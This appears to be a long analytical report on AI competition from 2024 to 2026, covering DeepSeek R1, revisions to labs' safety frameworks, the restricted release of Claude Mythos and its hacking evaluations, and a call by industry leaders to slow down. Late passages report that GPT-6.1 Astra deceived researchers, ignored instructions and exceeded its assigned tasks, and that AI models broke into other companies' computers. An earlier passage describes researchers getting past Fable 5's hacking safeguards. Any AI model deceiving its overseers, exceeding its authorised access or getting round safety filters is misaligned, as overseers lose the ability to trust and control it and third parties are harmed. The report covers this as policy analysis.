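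OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make that reasoning presentable. It also gave "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the raw reasoning.

A little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability. It also published a paper on how it had trained R1. OpenAI had kept its own model's weights and training methods secret.

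### What DeepSeek says it did

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training process that started from a general language model DeepSeek had released in December 2024. The researchers gave the model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it write 16 answers to each. A simple program gave points for a correct result and for the right format. The training then made the model more likely to write answers that scored above the average of the 16, and less likely to write the others.

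The training scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

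DeepSeek did not show this first version, R1-Zero, any examples of good reasoning. Its AIME score still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work. But the answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and more rounds of training, which included rewards for being helpful and harmless.

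The two companies' own results put the models close together:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile of human competitors | 89th | 96th |

DeepSeek probably learned from o1 mainly that this kind of training was worth doing on a large scale. It had published the training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and showed a preview of R1 in November, ten weeks after o1. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and Anthropic released one the following February. Hiding the method therefore gave OpenAI a lead of a few months at most.

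A less flattering explanation is *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train their base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they didn't include them on purpose. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek's base model, but it explains R1's reasoning less well, because OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that DeepSeek would have needed to copy.

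### A week in January

Investors took a week to react to the R1 paper. On January 27, shares of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls the loss the largest in one day for any American company. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart only the weekend before. As with ChatGPT, the product's popularity seems to have drawn more attention than the research.

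Investors were also reacting to DeepSeek's statement that the final training run of its base model cost about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. If good models were that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips. R1 could then have led them to spend less, which would have been an unusual way for a demonstration of AI capabilities to slow a race.

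Meta had reason to worry about DeepSeek R1, since its own Llama models had been the best-known open-weight models. *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Meta set up four teams to study DeepSeek's success. On January 29, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's ideas but would still spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to *Mark Zuckerberg* (Oreskovic, 2025). NBC Bay Area reports that he thought it was "way too early" to conclude that such spending was a mistake. Chinese companies also reacted. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and in February it promised to invest about $53 billion in computing over three years.

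On the evening of the crash, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This is a rare case of a chief executive saying outright that a rival's model would speed up his company's releases. It is hard to tell which releases he moved. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January.

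R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's secrecy. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In February the company began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, and in August it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2.

### A Sputnik moment for Washington

On January 26 the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison others had made about AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan. President Trump said the next day that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and that industry needed to concentrate on winning.

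Amodei drew a different lesson in an essay that week. He argued that R1 was less of a shock than it looked, because DeepSeek had roughly matched American models from seven to ten months earlier, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. But he expected much stronger AI to need millions of chips, and thought limits on selling chips to China could decide whether China had such AI at the same time as the United States. He therefore thought R1 made export controls more important. The controls would also benefit Anthropic by holding back its competitors.

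The government didn't follow this advice consistently. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. But it did adopt the language of a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that since DeepSeek the United States was perhaps three to six months ahead of China.

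Much of this policy came before the panic, though. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on the day R1 came out. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which they must have started working on before R1's release. R1 gave supporters of fast development a good argument for what they already wanted to do.

### Caution in both countries

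Some American reactions to R1 were cautious, but the caution was mostly about China. Several states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, amid worries about surveillance and censorship. Italy blocked the app over privacy, as it had blocked ChatGPT. Such bans protect users' data but don't slow the development of stronger models.

A few people worried about safety. Amodei said in February that R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information relevant to biological weapons, though he didn't think it was dangerous yet. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that a closer race was usually bad for safety. The race also led to some testing. The Action Plan told CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models, and it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn.

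In December 2024, a month before R1's release, 17 companies in China, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and for self-reliance in chips and software. Given their timing, his remarks may have been a reaction to R1, but they may also have continued China's longer history of regulating AI.

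A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study argues that Chinese leaders loosened their controls on AI when they thought the country was behind and tightened them when they felt confident. On that view, R1 could make China more careful, because a government that has caught up is freer to regulate. But China's weak economy in 2025 favored looser controls, so the study didn't predict which way policy would go.

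DeepSeek became more open about R1's dangers. In September 2025, eight months after people began downloading the model, Nature published an expanded version of DeepSeek's paper. The new version rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It also warns that people can trick the model into giving plans for making explosives, and that anyone who downloads it can train away its protections.

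### How far behind are the followers?

R1 made the American lead look very small, and the lead may have been unusually small then. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was narrowest around R1's release.

Epoch AI, a research institute, has the most fully explained estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models in 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors the open model, which counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of repeated random samples of the benchmark data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

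Another of the institute's figures supports the longer estimate. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since o1. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Governments also measure the lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared both models with American ones on 70 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer hacking result, from October.

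| Source | Model and ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 and 5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

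A reasonable estimate of DeepSeek's lag behind American models is about half a year, with a plausible range of four to eight months. Chinese models as a group have trailed by a similar amount, averaging seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, which also used tests that aren't public, put it eight months behind. Developers of open models may train harder for the public tests, which would make their models look better than they are. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, but its job includes promoting American leadership. CAISI's figures show the gap widening, whereas The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same.

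Headlines can make the gap look smaller or larger than this. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, a record low, but a small difference in scores can take months to close. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies had improved their defences against distillation.

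All these estimates compare models that people outside the companies can test. The lag behind the best unreleased models must be longer.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

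A decent argument for such a clause is that one company's refusal to give dangerous help protects few people if anybody can already get that help from a rival's model. But the clause also gives OpenAI an official reason to be less careful when a rival releases a model carelessly. The last condition limits how much less careful OpenAI could be, but if every company promised only to be somewhat safer than the worst one, the worst one would set the standard for all of them. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework include Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

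In the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic already said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause predates R1 by three months, so R1 can't have prompted it.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the threats its stricter security level had to protect against, excluding some employees who already had access to the systems holding the weights. Just over a week later, it applied that level to a model for the first time. Its February 2026 policy rewrite went further by making its promise to delay dangerous development depend on its lead over competitors.

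Google revised its framework on February 4, 2025, two weeks after R1's release. In the new version, Google says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. On the same day, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition for AI leadership as one reason. But large companies rarely write such documents in two weeks, so R1 may not have prompted these changes. The next version of the framework, in September 2025, was stricter in some ways. It added harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down to the list of risks.

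These changes came after R1, but nothing else links them to it. None of the clauses mentions DeepSeek, and when Kaplan explained Anthropic's rewrite, he spoke of competitors in general. R1 also couldn't have triggered OpenAI's clause. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as high-risk in July 2025, and that model was much more capable than R1.

By 2026 the clause had become more relevant. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released that February, as high-risk for hacking. Four months later, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's hacking tasks, and anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards. This seems close to the situation OpenAI had described in the clause. Laws now limit how far OpenAI could relax its rules in response. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, sets out how it meets its duties under California's and the European Union's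 AI laws, and OpenAI can't change those laws if a rival is careless.

### Less time for testing

Four days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the process said staff and outside testers now sometimes had only days to look for dangers, compared with months for earlier models. Some had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

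OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Both accounts can be true, because automated tests are faster but mainly find dangers that somebody thought to test for. METR, which evaluated o3 before its release, also said that it had done so in a relatively short time.

The link to R1 is again weak. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, but the rivals in its account were Meta, Google and xAI. The hurry also began before R1. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week. R1 may have added to the hurry, as Altman's promise to bring releases forward suggests.

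### When the follower is in another country

R1 showed people little that o1 couldn't already do, so it gave them little new reason to be cautious about AI. Any dangerous abilities had been on sale since September. But R1 did change people's idea of who could build such a model, how cheaply, and how long a lead lasts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the front-runner's safety depends on its distance from the second team, that kind of news makes the leader hurry. The companies that sped up after R1 were still ahead, so the tentative experimental finding about players who fall behind doesn't cover them.

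The follower's nationality mattered at least as much. If R1 had come from a company in Texas, Congress could have regulated that company and OpenAI alike. Congress can't regulate DeepSeek's training in China, so any rule for American companies can look like an advantage for Chinese ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Sacks made this argument again after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, saying that the United States couldn't risk slowing down through excessive regulation. Export controls and defences against distillation are popular because they slow Chinese companies without restricting American ones.

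The lag can also support the case for caution. A country that is half a year ahead can spend some of that time on safety without losing its lead, as long as it believes the estimate and the follower doesn't speed up. In the first weeks after R1, many Americans thought they had no such margin.

The lag also limits how long a company can keep dangerous abilities from the public. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop working attacks on software in ten test tasks, the model never refused. If the recent pattern holds, a company that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking has four to seven months before anyone can download a similar one.

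## What followed the announcement of Claude Mythos?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model well ahead of others at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not sell the model to the public. ChatGPT and R1 had reached the public as free products, so it is hard to separate what rivals learned about the technology from what they learned about its customers. The two are easier to separate in the case of Mythos.

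### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at hacking. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software, but it can also help criminals break in. Staff had been using an early version since February 24, after Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never run such a check before letting employees use a model widely.

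Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start, so it set up Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, which probably cost it less than that, since it set the prices itself.

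Anthropic's safety framework didn't require it to limit access to the model. The company judged that the catastrophic risks the framework covers, such as help with biological weapons, remained low, and it said it limited access for other reasons. A voluntary limit is better evidence of caution than one the company had already promised. But the framework would also have allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everybody.

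The announcement combined a warning with an argument for competing. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers who wouldn't handle them safely. It also called these abilities another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Karnofsky had worried that officials would hear only the argument for competing.

### OpenAI's answer

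A week later, on April 14, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.4 model that refuses fewer requests about security. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI's announcement (2026), which has the same title, doesn't mention Anthropic, but OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to open its security programme to hundreds of teams and thousands of individuals whose identities it had verified.

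OpenAI's terms were closer to Anthropic's than they first appear. Most people in OpenAI's programme would get existing models with fewer refusals, while GPT-5.4-Cyber was at first available only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI could also offer wider access more easily because it was adapting a model that was already on sale.

OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, so Mythos can't have prompted the programme, though it may have affected the timing and size of its expansion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledges that one could attribute the move to "Anthropic envy" but says a more secure way of releasing dangerous models is emerging. Both explanations may be true, since OpenAI adopted a form of restricted release and competed with Anthropic by offering it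 to more people.

Mythos also became a target for other developers to match. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting known flaws, while writing about a third as much text. Anthropic's lead on that test had lasted less than three months. However, OpenAI had probably begun work on GPT-5.6 before April, since frontier models take months to build. There is little sign that the Mythos announcement prompted OpenAI to build the model, though it did give the company a score to compare against.

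If news of Mythos had helped Chinese developers catch up, their lag in hacking should also have shrunk between the July and October estimates. Those estimates come from different tests, but they show no sign of a sudden gain.

### Repairs and independent tests

The organisations with access to Claude Mythos mostly used it to look for flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Companies still have to repair the flaws they find, so this number overstates how much safer software had become.

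Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at public records of serious flaws. Compared with their 2025 baseline, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more of these flaws in April and 262% more in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep rising because flaws often enter the records some time after their discovery.

Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that governments wanted to check Anthropic's claims for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute got early access and was well placed to judge, because it had been testing AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

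The institute also had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

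A month later, a newer version of the model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Was it marketing?

Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, as others had accused OpenAI over GPT-2. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention, and most people have no way to test the claim. The critics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos on many tests, and that its release hadn't led to a disaster.

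The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a more direct reason for doubt. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl's code, which experts and AI tools had already checked very thoroughly, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented.

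Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the claims weren't just hype. It combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, and partly because some tests were so easy that both models got close to full marks.

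The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Glasswing's partners found many more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million of free computing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage here was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

Anthropic also made it possible to check some of its claims later. It couldn't safely describe unrepaired flaws, so for many of them it published a *hash*, a short code computed from the text of the description. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written that description in April.

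Claude Mythos was a large advance, at least at exploiting flaws. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, because an accurate warning can also be good advertising. It may also have been short of computing power. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model. OpenAI later charged $5 for the same amount with GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher price could reflect high running costs or strong demand.

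### The June executive order

The US government responded with an executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, traces the order to Mythos in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order's focus on hacking supports this, as does Anthropic's account of working with officials on it for the ten weeks to the end of June.

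*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before any other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with the government. The order rules out a mandatory licence. It also directs the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

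According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting the heads of leading AI companies to the signing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and that some people in the industry wanted 14. One company's warning had led to a new policy in eight weeks, but competitive concerns had probably weakened the policy before the signing.

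### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, another Glasswing partner, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government heard about this, and on the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

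Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also thought that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the ban was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

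The government lifted the ban on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations.

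OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it, and OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

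### Safety measures or control of a strategic asset?

Some of the government's behaviour looks like ordinary caution. It acted after learning of a specific weakness and relented once Anthropic had dealt with it. While the ban was in force, it asked OpenAI to hold back a model about as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. The order gives agencies time to repair their own systems before a dangerous model spreads.

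Other parts are harder to explain as safety measures. The June 12 ban depended on nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic's foreign safety researchers could not. Such a rule is better suited to keeping a technology from other countries than to preventing misuse, although officials may have chosen it because it was the fastest legal tool they had. Officials also left weaker models on sale that could do what had alarmed them. The order lists American "global AI dominance" among its goals, and it gives the government first access to a model and a say in who gets it next. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order treats AI as a strategic asset as well as a new means of attack.

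A third possible motive is hostility toward Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting over the military use of Claude since early in the year. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and suspected them of punishing a company they disliked. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, observed at the time that the treatment of GPT-5.6 counted against the idea that only Anthropic had to wait. Still, the government asked OpenAI for a delay before launch, whereas it forced Anthropic to withdraw a product already in use. Hostility may have made the measure harsher without being the reason for it.

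Most plausibly, officials wanted both safety and control. A government that sees a model as something like a weapon will want to get it first and keep it away from enemies. The measures are therefore weak evidence that the warning slowed anything down, because a government can delay a public release by a few weeks, use the model in the meantime, and still want companies to build the next one as fast as possible.

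The limits may also have put American companies at a disadvantage. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow these companies and help Chinese ones sell rival models abroad. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the government hadn't published its voluntary framework by mid-October, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the limits' benefits outweigh this disadvantage.

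### Nine weeks, and then a habit

Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public for nine weeks, and it had never promised to withhold them for longer. In April it said it didn't plan to offer Mythos Preview generally but wanted to sell similar models once it had better safeguards. Fable 5 fits that description. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI rates as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

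Anthropic used the time to build safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Government and private testers then spent thousands of hours trying to get around them. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, a change that it said had real drawbacks for its relationships with customers. It would have had little reason to do all this if it only wanted attention. But GPT-5.5 had come out by mid-May, so pressure from OpenAI may also have influenced the launch date.

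Restricted release soon became common for models that are good at hacking:

| Model | First users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | About 50 organisations | About 150 more from June 2, but not the public |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 14 | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Through identity checks |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9 | Trusted Glasswing partners | Fable 5, with more safeguards, for the public on the same day |
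| GPT-5.6, June 26 | A small group known to the government | Government approval reported on July 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Some cybersecurity customers | Other paying customers later |

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's limits as a sign of caution and its abilities as a win over competitors. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "safety has to become our top priority". *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. On October 6, Anthropic turned its own temporary arrangement into a permanent programme with three levels of access, which covers new models as they come out.

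OpenAI went further with its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled the launch planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Seeing these failures led OpenAI's staff to more restraint than Mythos's abilities had. Cancelling the model meant giving up the money that a restricted release could still have brought in from large customers. But OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that month, so it still had new products to sell.

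Companies' habit of restricting access is fairly narrow. They limit who can use a model's most dangerous capabilities and for how long, but they keep using the model themselves. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, and withholding it from customers did nothing to stop them from using it to build its successors.

### A warning without a race?

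Mythos caused less of a race among companies than ChatGPT did. OpenAI adapted an existing model and expanded an existing programme, a much smaller response than Google's code red to ChatGPT. One likely reason is that Anthropic wasn't offering a popular new product that could take customers from its rivals. OpenAI was also building better models anyway and had less to learn from the news. Google, as a Glasswing partner, could use the model for defence instead of guessing how good it was.

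The warning reached people who could act on it. Software makers looked for flaws, a British agency ran tests, and the US government set up a process for seeing models early. On this evidence, a company can deliver much of the warning with less commercial pressure by announcing a model without releasing it. This worked partly because defenders could use the same model to reduce the danger. A company that withheld a model for its knowledge of biological weapons couldn't give it to fifty organisations to fix the human body's vulnerabilities.

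The pressure remained, though, and some of it moved to the government, which now wanted early access to the model and a say in who else got it. Outsiders could check Anthropic's claim only because the company let some of them. The AI Security Institute's results are the most convincing evidence against the charge that the announcement was marketing, since the institute used its own tests and published what the model couldn't do. Without a tester like that, a company could frighten its rivals into hurrying by calling its model dangerous, even if it was no better than theirs.

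The June ban may also lead companies to decide that it is safer not to disclose models like Mythos. After Amazon's researchers found a weakness, Anthropic lost its best product within days of launch and did not get it back for almost three weeks. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if doing so can lead to enforcement.

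## Why did AI companies call for a slowdown in autumn 2026?

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that companies should improve frontier AI more slowly. In the months before, AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, solved a famous mathematical problem and taken over part of the research at the companies that built them. These events may explain the change of tone, but so may the coming election and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares.

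### From June to September 12

Anthropic had raised the idea of a slowdown before any of the break-ins became public. On June 4 it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the world's leading labs to slow down or pause for a while. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic wanted all the leading labs to take part and to be able to show that they had slowed. The call therefore didn't require Anthropic to do anything until its rivals agreed.

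On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that other companies soon reported. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a case on August 5. Google's Gemini had got into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

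OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's own leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a much gloomier essay, *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

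On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The same day, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

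In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

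According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

The AI leaders had agreed to less than it seemed. Altman promised to bring in evaluators with employee-like access, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk backed no specific policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Restricting release in this way doesn't slow development inside the company.

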